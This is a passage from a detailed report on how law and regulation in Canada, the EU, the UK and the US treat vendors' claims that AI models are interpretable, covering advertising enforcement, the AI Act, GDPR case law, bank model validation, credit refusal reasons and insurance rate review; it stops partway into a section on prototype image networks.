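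Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department first fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. When a system above the lowest level contributes to denying someone a benefit or service, the department must explain to that person the criteria the system applied, the operations it performed on their data, and the main factors behind the decision. Taken literally, this requires the explanation to be faithful, since an account of operations the system never performed would not comply.

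Above the lowest level, Canada also requires the department to arrange a peer review by someone other than the vendor, usually a qualified expert from government, a university, a non-profit or a specialist firm. The department must publish at least a plain-language summary of the findings before the system goes live. If the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it. The directive doesn't tell the reviewer to test explanations, so a reviewer could check data quality thoroughly and still accept the displayed explanations untested, but a reviewer who wants to test them has a basis for asking.

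The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI are voluntary. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published them, and updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual results, including by naming the key factors and stating what changes to the input would have led to a different result. The stated changes are easy to check. If the supplier says that an applicant with two more years of residence would have qualified, the buyer can enter two more years and see whether the result changes. The buyer, or an auditor it appoints, is responsible for checking. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer who attaches them without adding terms can enforce the supplier's duty but has no agreed penalty for a breach.

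The UK relies on published records. Central government departments must fill in an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. A record gives the tool's purpose, its supplier, the type of model, the data, the human role and the known risks. The department writes the record, partly from information the supplier provides, and a central team reviews the draft, but nobody has to test the tool. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. A journalist or a rival vendor could use a record to spot a dubious claim of interpretability, but would need access to the tool to disprove it.

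### When "interpretable" needs evidence

If a vendor advertises more than any of these instruments requires, advertising law applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An objective claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false, so vague praise needs no evidence. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that cites a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", must have that proof.

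| Wording in a brochure | Is it an objective claim? |
|---|---|
| "AI you can trust" | Probably not |
| "Inherently interpretable" | Arguably, depending on the audience and the rest of the brochure |
| "The grade depends only on the ten scores shown" | Yes, and one grade that changes while the scores stay the same would disprove it |
| "Radiologists catch more errors with our display" | Yes, and it needs a study with radiologists |

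The second row is the difficult one. A vendor accused of deception could cite Rudin and Lipton on the many meanings of "interpretable", but that defence would not work for every product. To a technically informed buyer, "inherently interpretable" means at least that the reasons for the model's output don't come from a separate post-hoc method. A company that used the phrase for a neural network with Shapley explanations attached would be making a false statement even on the most generous reading.

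Pictures matter too, because the FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives. A screenshot of a knee X-ray with an arrow from "bone spur: severe" to "grade 3" implies that the software based the grade on the bone spur finding. If the software computes the grade separately from that finding, the vendor has implied something untrue, even if every sentence in the advertisement is true.

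An untested claim would be harder to act against than a false one. Merry and colleagues found that some model types count as explainable by convention, so a vendor could say that experts expect no further evidence for a decision tree. That answer is fair for a small tree, but the same answer is poor for a prototype network, since even the bird classifier's developers did not test its grounding.

### Actions over AI claims

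The closest precedent is a Texas case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product for summarising patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model made up. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine. For five years, if it advertises such a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. A vendor that advertised "99 per cent faithful explanations" would be in much the same position, because it would be attaching a precise number to a term that few customers could define.

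The FTC has brought several cases of its own. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but the images came from about 100,000 people. In April 2025 the agency announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right 53 per cent of the time on general-purpose text. Both companies agreed to stop making such claims without evidence.

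Evolv Technologies sold AI-based weapons scanners to customers that included school districts. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

None of these cases concerned interpretability, and there appears to be no published enforcement action that did. The IntelliVision case comes closest because it involved bias and training data, which a customer can't see from a model's everyday output. All four cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on what evidence an AI vendor needs. Interpretability claims are also harder for a regulator to check than accuracy claims. A regulator can compare an advertised accuracy of 98 per cent with a measured 53 per cent, but there is no agreed measure of interpretability.

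A vendor that deceives a federal agency also risks liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood also has to be material to the government's decision to pay. That would be hard to show if the vendor only called its model interpretable in a brochure, but much easier if it made a specific promise in the contract.

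### What a contract can add

The brochure may have no contractual force at all. Many commercial contracts state that the written document is the entire agreement, which can shut out whatever the sales team said beforehand. So a buyer who is paying extra for interpretability should copy the claim into the contract, in words that a test could contradict. For instance, a public hospital buying the knee X-ray model from earlier could have the vendor promise that:

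- the software computes the grade only from the ten displayed scores, using a formula that the vendor discloses;
- each score agrees with the hospital's own radiologists on at least an agreed share of new X-rays, including X-rays where the sign appears without the others that usually accompany it;
- radiologists who see the scores catch more wrong grades than radiologists who see only the grade.

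These promises cover faithfulness, grounding and usefulness, in that order, and the hospital doesn't have to buy all three. Usefulness is the most expensive to test, so a small hospital might reasonably drop that promise, as long as it doesn't then pay for a benefit to its radiologists that nobody has measured.

The contract should also specify who runs the test, on which data, and what counts as a pass. The hospital should choose the X-rays itself and keep them from the vendor until the test. It should also test the installed product because, as Zava points out, a demonstration on a separate version of a model doesn't show how the service a buyer will use behaves. If the vendor won't show the hospital its formula or its weights, the two could agree on an independent examiner who signs a confidentiality agreement.

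A false claim has to have a consequence. The hospital could hold back part of the price until the product passes, give the vendor 60 days to fix a failure, and return the product for a refund if it still fails. Holding money back is better than a right to damages because the hospital can do it without suing. Vendors will object that this raises their costs, and some will charge more or not bid. A vendor that is confident only about accuracy can remove the word "interpretable" from its offer and compete on accuracy.

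Finally, the promise must still hold after updates. GSA's final clause is a useful starting point. As Zava describes it, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a replacement model for at least 30 days before retiring the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. It must also report within seven days if it finds that a change has materially degraded performance or truthfulness, or weakened the model's safeguards. But an update could add a hidden path that bypasses the displayed scores without affecting accuracy, and the contractor could reasonably think it had nothing to report. The hospital's contract should therefore require notice of any change to how the software computes the scores or the grade, and a repeat of the original test before the new version is used.

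## What do the EU AI Act and data protection law require?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, so a hospital or bank in the European Union won't have to put everything into its contract. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applications or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as most medical imaging software. The Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually the vendor, and some on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

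The Act's requirements don't favour inherently interpretable models, though they may not apply to the simplest ones. Software that only follows rules written entirely by people isn't an AI system under the Act, so a triage checklist that doctors drew up by hand wouldn't be covered. It's less clear whether the Act covers a scorecard with points fitted from data, such as Chi and Birbil's, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave room to argue that some very simple statistical models don't count either.

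### What buyers and overseers must be able to do

Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A doctor can interpret "14 per cent risk of a fracture within ten years" without understanding how the model computed it, as long as the instructions explain the figure. A well-documented black box can therefore comply. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose system has none can leave this out.

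The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and an examiner can rely on the word "correct". If the instructions for the knee X-ray model state that the grade depends only on the ten displayed scores, but the software also has a hidden path from the image to the grade, the instructions are wrong and the vendor has broken Article 13. This is close to requiring faithfulness, but it only affects vendors who make the claim in the instructions. A vendor who made it only in a brochure might not be in breach.

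Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. These requirements too are about usefulness, and the "interpretation tools and methods available" that the article mentions could include post-hoc explanations. But a false display makes these duties harder to meet. If the bone spur score actually responds to the brand of X-ray machine, a radiologist who trusts it will misinterpret the output and may miss an obvious anomaly. An examiner could reasonably argue that a vendor who relies on the scores for oversight has to show that they are grounded. The article doesn't explicitly require this, and it qualifies all these duties with "as appropriate and proportionate".

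### What the vendor must write down

Article 11 requires the vendor to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system. Annex IV lists the contents, several of which bear on interpretability:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the relevance of the different parameters;
- how the software components feed into one another;
- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need in order to interpret outputs;
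- signed test reports, and the metrics the vendor used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements.

Like the model description in FDA's draft, an accurate file could expose a hidden path and so provide evidence of faithfulness. A vendor would also record any tests of grounding or usefulness there. But Annex IV doesn't specify such tests, so a vendor that had measured only accuracy could submit a long file that looks complete. Authorities and outside assessors can get the file on request, but a buyer has no general right to see it and has to rely on the instructions or its contract.

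### Who checks

Who assesses a system before it goes on sale depends on its use, not on how readable its model is. The table lists the procedures in Article 43, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the dates the requirements start to apply.

| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and most other Annex III uses | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
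| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the vendor has fully applied harmonised standards | The vendor or a notified body, as the vendor chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Knee X-ray software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | A notified body, as part of the medical device assessment | 2 August 2028 |

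A notified body is an organisation, often a commercial testing firm, that a national authority has designated to assess products. A vendor that assesses its own system instead follows a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The vendor checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system complies, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. The procedure does not require outside testing. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the system.

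A CE mark on a credit model therefore means only that the vendor has declared the model compliant. If the vendor reasoned that the model met Article 13 because it was inherently interpretable, but never tested whether it was, the mark rests partly on an untested claim. A bank buying the model could easily mistake the mark for independent confirmation of that claim.

Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests from the vendor, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the vendor's don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if it needs them to assess conformity and has exhausted all other reasonable means. For the X-ray model, correcting the bone spur score on screen could disprove the claim without the parameters, if the grade didn't change as the vendor said it would. If the grade did change that way, a hidden path might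 still contribute to it, and checking for one might require the parameters.

Still, a notified body assesses compliance with the Act, which doesn't require a vendor's model to be inherently interpretable. The body has a reason to test the claim only if the vendor relies on it, for instance by saying that radiologists will use the concept scores to catch errors.

The 2026 amendments to the Act, in the official text on EUR-Lex, assign codes to AI systems by technology in order to match them with competent notified bodies. The codes do not indicate whether a person can read the model. Systems based on symbolic AI or expert knowledge have their own code, but a scorecard fitted to a table of patient data shares a code with a neural network trained on the same table, and a prototype network shares one with other image models.

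After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and, in narrow circumstances, its source code. A company that gives them or a notified body misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Repeating a doubtful claim to an authority is therefore riskier than printing it in a brochure.

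### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved amendments that postponed them to the dates in the table. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

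The delay can last longer for systems already on the market, because they are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private lender could therefore still buy an exempt model in the 2030s, with an interpretability claim that even the vendor has never had to assess under the Act.

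Two other amendments affect what examiners will see. Small and mid-sized companies will be able to supply their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited for those products. The requirements it may limit include Articles 13 and 14, so the transparency and oversight rules for medical devices could end up partly in device law. The change must not reduce the overall level of protection.

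Harmonised standards matter because Article 13 is so general. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a vendor who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. International standards on explainability don't carry this presumption by themselves.

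It is unclear whether the finished standard will contain a measurable test of interpretability, which the Act doesn't require. The standard could list only what the instructions should contain, and a vendor could then gain the presumption of compliance without checking that its displayed reasons were true. A standard that required assessors to change the displayed scores and check the output would do far more for faithfulness. For now, a vendor has to describe its solution in the technical documentation, which in effect lets it choose its own definition of "interpretable".

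### What the Act gives the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected borrower could use this right, but it doesn't cover a patient whose X-ray was read by software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

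The deployer owes this explanation, so a bank that can't explain its model needs the vendor's help. The EU's model clauses for procurement are meant to secure such help for public buyers. The article requires an explanation that is useful to the reader. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. A false explanation would not do that, because the borrower would waste effort disputing the wrong factor. But a bank can take its reasons from either a post-hoc method or a scorecard, and no one has to test them before the borrower reads them.

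The right in Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on the article, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that the right covers no high-risk systems until December 2027.

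### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often provides it for decisions made entirely by software, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when those decisions significantly affect them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

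A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough to comply.

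CK went to court again, and the Austrian court appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK needed to know which of her data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also concluded that, to let her check this information, the company should provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the company to provide.

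The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so the explanation must match how the decision was made. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it is inadequate if the decision was made another way. The Court said that if the company's real profiling gave a different result from the equal weighting it described, the company had to explain the difference.

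A readable model can also fall short because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. A company has to meet it even if its model is complicated. A lender couldn't comply by sending an applicant 2,000 weights, even if every one was correct. The five-line scorecard would probably pass if the lender added a sentence or two about which lines counted against the applicant.

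The judgment also bears on grounding, though less directly, because the person must be able to understand which personal data the company used. Suppose a credit model calculates a "stability" score partly from an applicant's address. Telling the applicant only that "low stability" counted against them would probably not be enough, because they wouldn't know the company had used their address.

None of this obliges a lender to use an interpretable model. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, and left the Austrian court to decide. A lender can give such an answer for a black box too, and it is as easy to check as the similar statements in the EU's procurement clauses. But it only partly explains the procedure, because "You would have qualified without the late payment" can be exactly true of a model that also penalises people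 for their postcode.

### Trade secrets and verification

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see.

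This may be the most useful part of the judgment for an examiner. An authority that held Dun & Bradstreet's formula and CK's data could recalculate the score and compare it with what the company had told her. CK has a right to a true explanation, but she would have trouble checking it this way herself because she has no clear right to everything she would need. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for the person to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice did not say that it must be, and it did not adopt the expert's list.

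This kind of check happens only after someone complains, and it covers a single decision. It may also require outside help, as it did in Vienna. A vendor that shows wrong reasons to one applicant in ten could go unnoticed for years if the complaints come only from the other nine.

### The UK's advice to buyers

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the Court's ruling doesn't bind British courts. But the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has gone further than the EU in recommending which kind of model to use. Its guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute and first published in 2020, favours interpretable models where they suit the task, particularly where the data are well structured. Under the guidance, an organisation should use a black box only after considering the risks to the people affected and satisfying itself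 that additional explanation tools will be adequate.

An organisation that buys a system to make decisions about people remains responsible for explaining those decisions and can't pass that responsibility to the vendor. It should therefore find out before the purchase whether the system will let it explain them. The ICO's guidance on this isn't legally binding, and the ICO put it under review after Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

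The guidance is less helpful on how to tell whether a model deserves the label. An annex comments on how interpretable each of the main types of algorithm is. It describes case-based reasoning with prototypes, the approach behind prototype networks, as interpretable by design. A buyer who relied on that annex could accept a prototype network without testing its grounding.

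## What do bank and insurance supervisors check?

Large banks have been checking models for decades, because a model that misjudges risk can lose them a lot of money. They call this validation, and ideally the people who do it neither built the model nor profit from its use. A vendor's claim that its model is inherently interpretable should therefore get closer scrutiny from a large bank than from most other buyers. The bank mainly decides how close that scrutiny is, because American supervisors now offer advice on validation instead of rules.

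### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

For fifteen years the main American guidance on model validation was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation has three components. The first is conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design and assumptions, the choice of data, and the developer's own tests. The second is outcomes analysis, which for a credit model means comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. The third is monitoring the model in use. The agencies also want "effective challenge" from experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

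The agencies mention interpretability only as an example. They say that for some models, it may be more practical to assess conceptual soundness through "interpretability measures", or by comparison with other models, than by evaluating the theory behind the model. They don't define an interpretability measure, so one validator might change the displayed parts and watch the output, while another might file a chart printed from the vendor's software.

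A bank that buys a model is still expected to validate it, using its own staff or outsiders. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but says the same principles apply, so the bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance. SR 11-7 was firmer and told banks to require evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the product.

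Supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The new version also omits detailed passages on validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A validator who reports to the executive sponsoring a purchase is badly placed to say that the vendor's claim is untested, and the guidance now covers such conflicts only in general terms.

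The guidance also leaves out many of the models in question. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, so a language model that displays its concepts isn't covered. They also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The five-line scorecard may or may not be covered, because using it takes only addition but its points came from statistical fitting. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it is less relevant to smaller banks, which often buy models from vendors because they can't afford to build their own.

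At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to rescind its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. That document also says that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### What a validator can do with a vendor's model

*Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes what large banks do in practice. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, wrote it with a working group that included Citibank and JPMorgan Chase. It came out shortly before SR 26-2 and describes practice under the old guidance.

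When a bank builds its own model, validators first try to recreate it from the data. They then test the model on applicants from a later period, compare it with simpler models, and ask whether each learned relationship makes business sense. If the model is complex, its developers usually have to show that the complexity improves accuracy enough to justify it. Recreating a model is strong evidence about faithfulness, because a validator who has rebuilt the whole calculation would notice anything hidden that affected the output.

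A model labeled "inherently interpretable" is still subject to all of this. In credit, the label often means the developer limited the number of inputs, the depth of the trees or the shape of the relationships. FinRegLab points out that such models can still involve complex mathematics that needs careful testing. They can also contain latent features, which are intermediate quantities the model calculates from its inputs, as FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* explains. Suppose a model's three most important latent features each combine an applicant's total debt, number of credit cards and credit score. A validator could print all three and still struggle to say how one more card would affect the model's output.

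With a vendor's model, the bank may not be able to recreate anything. Some vendors routinely hand over detailed reports on their variables, model structure and test results, while others cite competition and share much less. FinRegLab suggests finding out before choosing a vendor, and its list of things to ask about includes:

- the data sources, and how well the samples represent the relevant applicants;
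- the variables, the type of model and its basic structure;
- any post-hoc tools the vendor uses for compliance;
- how the vendor tested its method for producing refusal reasons, and the results;
- how much it will share so that the bank can do its own analysis.

The fourth item is the most useful for judging an interpretability claim because it is a request for results. But the list doesn't include a question about whether the vendor has tested that claim, so the bank would have to add one. If the vendor won't answer, the bank can monitor the model more closely, investigate jointly with other banks, or buy from another vendor. The bank remains responsible for the model whichever option it chooses.

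### The duty to give true reasons

American law is much stricter about what lenders tell applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must disclose its principal reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful to the model, whether it is a scorecard or a neural network. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons.

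A notice can go wrong in several ways, going by FinRegLab's account of the rules. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| What the notice says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our internal standards" | It names no factor |
| "Length of residence", picked from a sample form because nothing on the form matched the real factor | The lender never scored it |
| "Credit use too high", sent to someone the model marked down for barely using credit | The factor is right but the direction is wrong |
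| Four accurate reasons, but not the bankruptcy that triggered an automatic refusal | It omits a principal reason |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars about how this duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. The second, 2023-03, dealt with the sample forms. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that, according to the agency, choosing the closest reason on the form is not enough if it doesn't reflect the actual reason.

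The CFPB withdrew both circulars as of 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and Regulation B still apply, so giving a false reason is still unlawful, but lenders have lost the agency's clearest statement that complexity doesn't excuse noncompliance. In 2026 the trade publication National Mortgage Professional described a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message as 2022-03. The number may be a misprint of the older one, so a lender shouldn't rely on the new circular without seeing the document.

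Some states are adding their own requirements. From 1 January, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This will help someone whose file contains another person's missed payment, but it will be less useful to someone whose data are all correct, because a list of inputs doesn't show which ones mattered.

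### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard shows how many points each factor added, but the lender still has to decide which factors were the "principal" ones. For example, the applicant with 16 points on the five-line scorecard, where 10 or more means refusal, got 9 for a late payment, 6 for credit use and 1 for having many credit lines.

Some lenders compare the applicant with the best possible score. The late payment then ranks first, at 9 points above the minimum, and credit use ranks second, at 6.

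Official guidance also allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. On this card, those people have 9 points, the same number a single late payment adds. Suppose nine in ten of them got their 9 points for a late payment and the rest for credit use, so they average 8.1 points for late payment and 0.9 for credit use. The applicant is then only 0.9 points worse than average on late payment but 5.1 points worse on credit use, so credit use becomes the first reason.

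Both lists are true, and the lender could defend either, but they would lead the applicant to do different things, such as disputing the late payment or paying down the cards. So a readable model doesn't determine a single list of reasons. Another equally accurate scorecard might also weigh the same applicant's record differently. A readable model does remove the need to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method.

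Lenders then group related factors, which can change the notice again. FinRegLab gives an example in which an explanation method splits an applicant's low score among eight inputs. The four largest contributions, two of 0.2 and two of 0.15, are all for recent missed payments on cards. A notice that listed the top four would in effect give the same reason four times. If the lender adds them together, missed payments contribute 0.7, credit use 0.2, and unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy 0.1 each, so the applicant learns about all four problems. Bad grouping can hide a specific reason behind a vague heading. Readable models have this problem too, once they have many similar inputs.

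### Testing the reasons

Some lenders at first took the reasons they gave for refusals from a second model that imitated the real one, which is the kind of explanation Rudin criticises. FinRegLab says lenders shouldn't use this method for refusal notices.

It also sets out a way to test whatever method a lender uses. The lender takes a refused applicant and one of the reasons on the notice, such as recent missed payments. It replaces all the applicant's values for missed payments with those of one of the best applicants, chosen at random, then scores the altered application. The score should improve, and the reason should fall down the list or disappear. The lender repeats this with other good applicants, with the remaining reasons, and with a large sample of refusals. It should also test factors that aren't on the notice. If changing one of them improves the score more than changing the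 listed ones, the notice may have left out a principal reason.

This tests faithfulness without requiring the model's weights. A bank could run it on a vendor's product if it could submit altered applications and see the scores and reasons. FinRegLab concedes that the test is imperfect, since a high risk can be attributed to several related factors. The result also depends on which applicants are used for comparison. Giving the scorecard applicant the best applicants' values would remove 9 points for the late payment and 6 for credit use. The test would therefore rank the late payment first and seem to contradict a lender that had compared the applicant with those who narrowly passed, even though that lender's arithmetic was exact. An examiner should find out which comparison the lender used before calling the order of its reasons wrong.

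FinRegLab and economists at Stanford used a similar approach to evaluate explanation tools on several types of credit model. They tested open-source tools and products from seven companies, including H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI. To measure fidelity, they altered the inputs that a tool had identified as important and recorded how far, and in which direction, applicants' scores moved. They also assessed the tools' consistency and usability. According to FinRegLab's summary, some tools reliably found the inputs that mattered to an individual's score, and others did not. Many of the tools based on SHAP, a popular software library for Shapley explanations, did well.

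A bank can't trust an explanation tool just because a specialist company sells it. Good results for SHAP-based tools don't guarantee good results on the bank's own model either, because accuracy also depends on the type of model and on details such as the comparison group. A few banks formally validate their choice of explanation tool, while many others test tools less formally. Lenders test the wording of their notices on customers much less often, so even a bank that has checked whether its reasons are faithful to the model may not know whether applicants understand them.

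### Accepting a model that nobody can fully explain

Supervisors outside the United States face the same difficulty. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it, for example through expectations that directors understand the bank's models and that validators judge whether the models are sound. The paper argues that such expectations would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and that post-hoc explanations can't be relied on to solve this problem because they may be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

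The paper suggests that supervisors may have to accept a trade-off and allow models with limited explainability if these perform better and the bank manages the risks properly. Its example is the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set an output floor, which stops a model from reducing the capital requirement below a fixed level.

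This is sensible for capital, because a floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. It works less well for lending decisions, where a refused applicant has no equivalent protection and needs the true reason for the refusal. The proposal would also make the interpretable label less valuable to vendors, since a bank could get a black box approved on its performance and safeguards.

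The paper also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which gives insurers a similar choice. They could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones with tools such as Shapley values while recognising the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, they could consider a simpler model. Where an insurer can't explain a system well enough, it should consider other safeguards, such as human oversight. An insurer that took the first option would still need a way to check a vendor's claim that its system is simple and explainable.

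### What insurance regulators ask about each variable

In the United States, the states regulate insurance prices. State laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers in many lines of business must file their rates with the state's insurance department. In some states they must also wait for approval before using them. If an insurer used a predictive model to help set its rates, the department may review the model too.

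The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, has published a white paper on how to review insurers' models. It was written mainly for generalised linear models, which are closely related to the scorecard, and later additions cover tree-based and additive models. It suggests that reviewers find out what each variable measures, where the data came from, how the insurer selected the variable, and whether its effect is statistically significant. It also suggests asking for a "rational explanation" of each variable, meaning a plausible account of why it is connected with the risk of a loss, in terms an ordinary educated person could follow.

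A rational explanation is easy to give for annual mileage, because people who drive more have more chances to crash. It may be too easy to give for other variables. Suppose a car insurer charges less to customers who ask for a quote several weeks before they need cover. It could say that people who plan ahead also drive carefully. The insurer doesn't have to prove this plausible explanation, and the variable might be a proxy for income or job security. Requiring a rational explanation shows that somebody has thought about the variable and may keep out arbitrary ones, but it doesn't test grounding.

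The reviewer can check more than a refused borrower can, because a filing can include the complete table of rating factors. With that table, the department can recalculate a premium and confirm that nothing else went into it. This is harder when one of the factors is a score from a vendor's model, because the table shows how the insurer uses the score but not how the vendor produced it. The department then has to get the model from the vendor, which will often ask it to keep the details confidential.

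Credit law and insurance rate review also treat strange variables differently. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB said lenders must disclose the specific reasons for an adverse decision even if consumers would be surprised or angered by the data used. A lender can therefore comply by giving a reason that is true but makes no sense to the applicant, while an insurer may have to remove a variable that predicts losses if no one can think of a reason why it does.

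## Do image models that explain by example decide the way they show?

A prototype network shows stored training images as the reasons for its decisions. A hospital that buys one can recalculate only the last steps of a decision, whereas an insurance department can recalculate a premium from a complete filing. In its guidance, the ICO nevertheless calls this approach interpretable by design. Researchers who tested such networks found that a displayed match could look convincing while the network was responding to something the reader couldn't see.

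### From photo to score

Chen and colleagues named their bird classifier ProtoPNet, and many later prototype networks build on it. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary image-recognition network without its final layer, turns the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is a list of at least 128 numbers.
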